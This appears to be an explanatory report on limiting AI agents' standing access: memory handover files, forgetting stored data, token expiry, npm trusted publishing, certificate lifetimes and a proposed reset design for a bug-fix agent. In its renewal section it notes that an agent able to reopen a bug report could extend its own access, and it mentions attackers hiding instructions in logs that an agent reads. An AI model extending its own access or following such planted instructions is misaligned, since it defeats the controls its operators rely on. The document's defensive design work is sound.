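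The file may leave out something important. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), one method of compaction preserved an agent's continuity in 24 of 35 runs, while two others did so in 12 and 13. But lost context doesn't always affect the result. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) studied a small coding agent based on Google's Gemma 4 model. In runs without memory, the agent exactly repeated an earlier step 83 times, 53 of them after a compaction. Yet reminding it of its last finding made no measurable difference to whether it solved the task.

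Models are also getting better at selecting what to write down. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* compares notes different models kept while playing a Pokémon game. An earlier model recorded that "Weedle is a caterpillar Pokémon". At the same point in the game, Claude Opus 4.6 had ten organized files, including one that listed lessons from its failures, such as which items to throw away before entering a dungeon.

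But Zhang and colleagues give a good reason not to let an agent edit the same file indefinitely. When GPT-5.4 summarized the solutions to 19 puzzles at once, it could still solve all of them. When it updated its summary after each puzzle, its success rate fell to about 53% by the tenth round. It is probably safer to write a new handover file from the log each time, and to keep the log where people can read it but the agent can't.

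### Deleting what an agent has stored

Revising and deleting memory has received less research than storing and retrieving it. *Always-On Agents* counted which operations each of its 435 works mainly dealt with, and a work could count more than once:

| Operation | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 |
| Writing it | 200 |
| Updating it | 127 |
| Auditing how an agent used it | 88 |
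| Forgetting it | 66 |
| Rolling it back | 27 |

These counts don't cover the whole field, and the survey's search was especially thorough for work on deletion and recovery, so the real imbalance could be even larger. It does seem to be shrinking. The share of works that dealt with auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

Many systems that "forget" only make an old item less likely to come up, so the right search can still find it. Others delete the item but leave any summary or search index built from it. If the refund agent saved a customer's address in a note and then included it in a summary, deleting the note would leave the address in the summary.

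Rollback is harder because the company must also undo what the agent did based on a bad memory. This requires a record of which stored item led to which action. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery from bad memory succeeds or what it costs.

Newer tests are starting to cover part of this. *TEPA* (2026) examines whether an agent can abandon a remembered tool choice after a hidden change makes it wrong, and *VitaBench* (2026) includes memories that are only briefly useful or that conflict with later ones. Both concern information that goes out of date. Withdrawing a permission is harder, because the company must stop every copy of the old approval from influencing the agent, including copies in summaries and saved scripts. If the agent carries over only one short handover file, the company can delete it and write a new one.

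## Which safeguards hold up under deadline and cost pressure

Deleting a handover file, revoking a token, closing a session or destroying a snapshot takes seconds, but somebody has to remember to do it. When a web shop is down, people put these jobs off first, and judging by how many old credentials still work, they often never get back to them.

Five questions help to predict whether a safeguard will survive a week like that:

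- Does it work if nobody acts?
- Does it cost the team little at the time? A ten-minute delay today bothers a developer much more than a possible theft next year.
- Is it hard for the team to switch off? If it's easy, a team in a hurry probably will.
- Does it cover derived access, meaning anything the agent obtained or set up with its original permission, such as a second token or a scheduled job?
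- Is its failure visible? Leftover access doesn't break anything, so people may discover it only after an attack.

### Eight safeguards compared

The table applies these questions to eight common safeguards. The last column compares each one with keeping a long-lived token and a used machine. The answers are judgments, and some depend on how a company sets up the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Works if nobody acts | Cheap at the time | Hard to switch off | Covers derived access | Failure visible | Effect on the four pressures |
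|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual revocation | No | No | No | Only what people find | No | Worsens convenience and re-provisioning cost |
| Periodic access review | No | No | No | Only what is on the list | No | Worsens convenience |
| Automatic expiry | Yes | Yes, unless it interrupts a job | If the issuer sets the limit | No | Only if access ends too early | Worsens continuity and re-provisioning cost |
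| Per-job identity | Yes | Yes, after setup | If the service refuses older tokens | Partly | Only if a job fails | Relieves convenience and re-provisioning cost, worsens continuity in long jobs |
| Credential proxy | Against theft, but access remains | Yes, after setup | No | Only requests that pass through it | Partly, in its logs | Relieves convenience and re-provisioning cost |
| Restoring a clean image | If the platform does it | Usually | No | No | No | Relieves re-provisioning cost, worsens efficiency and continuity |
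| Spending cap | Yes | Yes, until the agent reaches it | If someone outside the team sets it | Yes, for spending from the same account | Yes | Relieves convenience, worsens continuity at the limit |
| Revocation after inactivity | Yes | Yes | If the issuer sets the limit | No | No | Worsens re-provisioning cost for rare jobs |

Manual revocation is the least reliable safeguard, even among people who have just done the harder work of setting up a safer method of access. vBrownBag's *Episode Followup* (2026) introduces an interview with Mike Fiedler, a security engineer at PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Fiedler's topics include why deleting the old token afterwards is "the step everyone forgets".

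Periodic access reviews have the same weakness on a larger scale. At 200 tasks a day, with one leftover key per task, a reviewer would have 18,000 keys to check every 90 days, which would take 50 hours at ten seconds each. Reviews make more sense for a short list, such as the ten or twenty rules that determine which jobs can get access.

Software can revoke unused credentials much more cheaply. A 90-day inactivity rule would have removed the 47% of tokens that BlueFlag found unused for that long, with little risk of an outage. But any use restarts the 90 days, so the rule won't remove access that a thief or a forgotten nightly job is still using.

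A spending cap leaves the agent's access in place but limits how much money it can lose. If the payment company caps refunds from the agent's account at $200 a day, the limit applies whether the request comes from the agent, a queue or a second agent. Small refunds also no longer need individual approval. But a daily cap still permits $6,000 of bad refunds in a 30-day month, so a single budget for the whole task is safer. Neither kind of limit prevents harm that involves no spending, such as emailing out the customer list.

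Restoring a clean image and using a credential proxy both make re-provisioning easier. But a hurried developer can still bypass the clean image by continuing an old session, or the proxy by pasting a token into the sandbox.

### A token that ends with its job

Automatic expiry and per-job identity look best in the table, and both have been tried at large scale outside AI. The simplest example is GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs such as tests. According to GitHub, it creates a new token at the start of every job, and the token expires when the job finishes. The token works only in the repository that contains the job's instructions. On GitHub's own machines, a job can't run for more than six hours, so its token can't last longer than that.

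Nobody has to request, store or delete this token. Developers have to do extra work to get a longer-lived one, so the easier choice is also the safer one.

GitHub also prevents a job from starting another by pushing a change with the token, even if the repository normally runs a job after every push. GitHub did this to prevent endless loops, but it also blocks one route to derived access, since each new job would have its own token. A job can still start another by explicitly requesting one.

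The arrangement works less well for long jobs. On a company's own machines, a job can run for five days, but GitHub will refresh its token for only 24 hours. GitHub tells users with longer jobs to use a personal access token or some other method. A job that takes 25 hours could lead a team to replace a token that expires within a day with one that lasts a year or more. Splitting the job in two would avoid this, but it takes more thought than creating a personal token.

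### npm's limits on publishing tokens

npm, the JavaScript registry, which GitHub owns, had a harder problem, because its users already had long-lived tokens and depended on them. Attackers had been stealing these tokens throughout 2025. In September, GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced shorter lifetimes, while admitting that frequent rotation can be difficult for automated jobs.

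GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) set a 90-day maximum lifetime for tokens that can publish. It also changed the expiry dates of existing ones so that none would last past 3 February 2026. On 9 December, GitHub revoked every remaining token of the oldest type, as it announced in *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). Developers who logged in by hand then got two-hour sessions.

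GitHub did in one day what the owners of most credentials leaked in 2022 hadn't done by 2026. It also caused the kind of disruption that makes owners hesitate. *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* (Gooding, 2026) describes broken release jobs, confusing errors and people who had to log in every two hours just to install private packages. No single team could switch the limit off, but pressure from many annoyed teams led npm to extend the sessions to 12 hours within three days.

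The replacement that npm prefers is trusted publishing, a form of per-job identity. It works in three steps:

1. A maintainer tells npm once which repository and which job may publish the package.
2. When the job runs, the service running it gives it a signed statement of which job it is.
3. npm compares the statement with the maintainer's settings and gives the job a short-lived token for that release.

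Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, writes that this needs little or no maintenance after setup. But developers objected to the setup. Adam Jones, whom Gooding quotes, complained that maintainers had to configure each package by hand on npm's website. Maintainers who kept tokens instead had to replace them in each repository, or about 406 times a year for 100 repositories with a 90-day limit.

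The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many widely used JavaScript projects, went further. OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing More Securely on npm* advised against trusted publishing for critical packages, partly because it couldn't enforce a second factor, such as a code from the maintainer's phone. npm has since dealt with much of this:

| Objection | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two-hour sessions are too short | Sessions last 12 hours |
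| Maintainers must set up each package separately | One command can set up many packages |
| Trusted publishing supports too few services | npm has added CircleCI, but not machines that teams run themselves |
| A job can publish without a second factor | Maintainers can require a person to approve each release with one |
| Tokens still work alongside trusted publishing | Maintainers can refuse tokens, and npm plans to end direct publishing with them in January 2027 |

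The bulk setup became available in February, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). For small projects, the Foundation preferred that a maintainer publish by hand with a second factor, then log out and delete the login token. Deleting the token is manual revocation again, though it matters less now that the session expires automatically.

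Figures on the adoption of trusted publishing are incomplete. In April, GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) reported that it covered a large majority of npm publishers, judged by the services they use. Those publishers could adopt it, but the figure doesn't show how many did. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled npm packages with regular releases and found a signed record of the build job for 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. These percentages don't quite measure adoption either, since a job can produce such a record and still publish with an ordinary token.

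A better but optional practice can spread quickly while use of the older one keeps growing. PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025) reports that the share of files uploaded through trusted publishing rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025. PyPI presents this as a success, and for a voluntary scheme it probably is. But total uploads also grew, from 241,000 to 377,000 a month, so uploads by other methods rose from about 217,000 to about 280,000.

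### Shorter lives for web certificates

A web certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real web shop and not an impostor. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to shorten certificate lifetimes in stages. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favor, none against and five abstentions. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favor. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* lists the stages, and the last column of the table shows what they mean for a company with 50 certificates.

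| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Fewest renewals a year for 50 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 46 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 91 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 183 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 388 |

The 200-day limit is now in force. DigiCert, a large issuer, moved to 199 days in February 2026 and plans to move to 99 in March 2027.

The Forum's main argument applies equally well to agents. Issuers already have to revoke certain faulty certificates within 24 hours, but according to the ballot, revocation "does not consistently occur as expected". Revocation also works only if somebody reports the problem, the issuer publishes the revocation and the browser looks it up, whereas expiry only requires the browser to check a date. A web shop with a broken tax module is unlikely to revoke an agent's access more reliably than professional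 issuers with a written deadline revoke certificates.

Shorter lifetimes are practical only because software handles renewals. At ten minutes each, 388 renewals by hand would take about 65 hours a year. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, chose a 90-day lifetime in 2015 because it was short enough to encourage automation but still allowed renewal by hand, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. It now considers the tools mature enough for shorter lifetimes. Ninety days is still its default, but it also offers six-day certificates and will lower its maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

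Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* advises renewing a certificate about two thirds of the way through its lifetime, which leaves time to fix a failure. It warns that programs set to renew every 60 days will no longer work, and recommends monitoring for failed renewals, which can cause downtime. In a survey of 1,001 IT and security leaders by DigiCert, which sells certificate management, nearly three quarters reported at least five hours of downtime from certificate problems in the past year.

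An expired certificate stops customers from reaching an online shop, so the shop's owner has a strong reason to automate renewal properly. An important difference with agents' tokens is that no outage prompts teams to end access on time. If a token expires, the agent stops and somebody notices, but if a token that should have expired still works, the agent keeps running as usual. Teams therefore quickly learn to prevent expiry from interrupting them, but not to notice access that lasts too long.

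### How teams get round the limits

Teams most often undermine a switch to short-lived credentials by keeping the old credential alongside the new one, often for a good reason. Until September 2026, an npm package could have only one trusted publishing configuration, so some maintainers kept a long-lived token for releases that it didn't cover (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). Fiedler (2026) also accepts that restricted tokens are sometimes the right fallback.

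In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package. The project had set up trusted publishing, but SecurityWeek reports that the attackers bypassed it with a long-lived token from the lead maintainer's account. The maintainer, whom Solar Designer (2026) quotes on a security mailing list, said the attackers had tricked him into installing malware on his computer. Trusted publishing did not prevent the attack because npm still accepted long-lived tokens. The same thing had happened at Cline a month earlier.

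The 90-day limit would hardly have helped. In the 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Expiry works well against forgotten credentials, but a thief who acts at once needs a token for only a few hours, so expiry does little against fast theft unless tokens expire within minutes.

Teams also get around safeguards by adding permanent exemptions. pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has an optional rule that rejects a release with weaker proof of origin than earlier ones had. The rule also blocks some legitimate releases, including a well-known security fix that a maintainer published by hand. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that had opted into the rule, and 37.1% of them exempt something from it. Most name one exact version, which is sensible, but 290 exempt a whole package. A team that exempted all of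 axios to admit one genuine release would also have admitted the attackers' release that followed. pnpm deletes unused exemptions only if the user tells it to.

A third method, which looks fully compliant, is to issue a fresh 20-minute token for each task from a single service account that can read every customer's records. Anyone who steals a token has 20 minutes to use everything the account can reach, which is enough time to copy a database. npm's tokens can also be broad, since one can cover up to 50 packages, according to npm's *About access tokens*.

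Per-job identity also fails if an attacker controls the job. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious npm versions that attackers had published through a project's own trusted publisher. These were under 3% of the malicious versions in the study, but that low share is weak evidence that trusted publishing is safer, because many of the attacked projects had never used it.

### When a renewed token amounts to standing access

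Automatic renewal is what makes short lifetimes bearable, and it can also cancel their effect. Say the invoice agent has a one-hour token, and its software gets a new one just before each expires. After a year the agent has used 8,760 tokens and has never been without access. By the count from Little's law, only about one credential was live at a time, which looks excellent. What matters is how long the software may go on renewing:

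*latest end of access = end of permission to renew + one token lifetime*

If the permission to renew has no end date, the access has none either.

Short-lived tokens still have some value here. A thief who copies only the current token loses access within the hour, and an administrator can stop the renewals without finding every copy. But the agent, and anyone who misdirects it, has the same access as with a permanent key.

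npm's 90-day limit had a gap of this kind. Automated jobs can't type in a code from a phone, so npm let their tokens skip the second factor. Until the summer of 2026, such a token could also create other tokens, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). A thief could therefore replace a stolen token before it expired. GitHub now requires a person with a second factor for that.

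Access can be renewed without a refresh token. A GitHub job that runs every night gets a new token each time for as long as its instructions stay in the repository, so the lasting permission is in the instructions rather than the token. With trusted publishing, it is in the maintainer's settings. According to npm, a new setup lapses if nobody publishes with it within two days, which removes abandoned attempts. Once used, it stays until somebody deletes it. A package can have up to ten setups and a job needs to match only one, so adding a strict setup doesn't block jobs that match a looser one.

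Web certificates may be a better model for renewal because they can renew automatically but still depend on a check that the applicant controls the website's domain. The Forum's ballot shortens how long an issuer can rely on an old check from 398 days to 10, and Let's Encrypt plans to cut its own limit from 30 days to 7 hours. A company that sells its domain will soon fail the check, and its certificate will expire without anyone revoking it.

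To renew its access, an agent's software usually only has to present its refresh token, which doesn't show whether the work is finished. If the agent is fixing a bug, for example, a program could instead check that the bug report is still open, that this agent is still working on it, and that the total time is within a limit. The agent must not be able to change the results of these checks, because if it can reopen the bug report, it can extend its own access.

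Let's Encrypt is introducing a compromise for certificate renewal, in which a website's owner publishes one record that stays the same at every renewal. This leaves a standing authorization in place, but the renewal program no longer needs access to the owner's more sensitive systems, so it may well be an improvement overall.

### A reset that a hurried team could keep

The company with the web shop could build its reset for the bug-fix agent mostly from safeguards that work without anyone's attention. An episode would be one GitHub job, and it would end when the agent submits its fix or after six hours, whichever comes first.

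| | What it covers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expires | Access to the repository | GitHub's per-job token, which ends with the job |
| Expires | Access to the invoice logs | A one-hour, read-only token, which software can renew only while the job is running |
| Rebuilt | The sandbox | A new machine from a clean image, which the platform destroys after the job |
| Rebuilt | The clean image | A nightly build that contains no credentials |
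| Saved | The fix | A pull request |
| Saved | The log | Storage that people can read and the agent can't |
| Saved | The handover file | At most one page, written again from the log each time, after a program has checked it for tokens |
| Fresh decision | Merging the fix, and any new instructions for later agents | A developer, as part of the normal code review |
| Fresh decision | New tools, wider permissions, refunds and scheduled jobs | Somebody outside the team that has the deadline |

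The agent's job ends before a developer reviews the fix. A review may take two days, and the agent needs no access during that time. If the developer asks for changes, a second job starts with new tokens, the pull request and the handover file. Restarting takes perhaps 20 seconds and some rereading, a small loss of continuity for a typical bug.

The job proves its identity and exchanges that proof for the one-hour token, so nobody needs to create a key for the invoice logs. The token comes from an account that can read only those logs. The company should give each kind of task its own account, restricted in the same way. If it has ten kinds of task, it maintains ten rules, however many tasks it runs.

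Those ten rules now grant the standing access, so they need end dates too. Each could expire after 90 days unless its owner renews it, with a first reminder after 60 days, following the two-thirds advice for certificates. Owners would then make one decision per rule each quarter and could reasonably be expected to read each rule.

The design also needs a quick, approved way around its limits, or developers will find their own. When a job runs out of time the night before a sale, a developer should be able to renew the agent's access for another six hours with one click and the same permissions. If the agent needs more than that, somebody can grant an emergency credential that the issuer cuts off after 24 hours. At two emergencies a day, the company has about two such credentials live at a time, compared with 180 if each lasts 90 days.

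Two measures make evasion harder. Where a service can refuse long-lived tokens, as npm can, the company should turn on that setting after the first successful job and have an administrator outside the team control it. A nightly program should list every credential, renewal rule and scheduled job without an end date, and send the list to a named person. The list should be empty on most nights, so a new entry will stand out.

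This reset suits a bug fix because the agent needs little access and leaves little running. The refund agent would also need a budget for each task, and a payment company that drops unconfirmed refunds after a day. An ordinary monitoring program should still watch for new invoice errors all night. It has standing access to the logs but can't follow instructions that an attacker hides in them.
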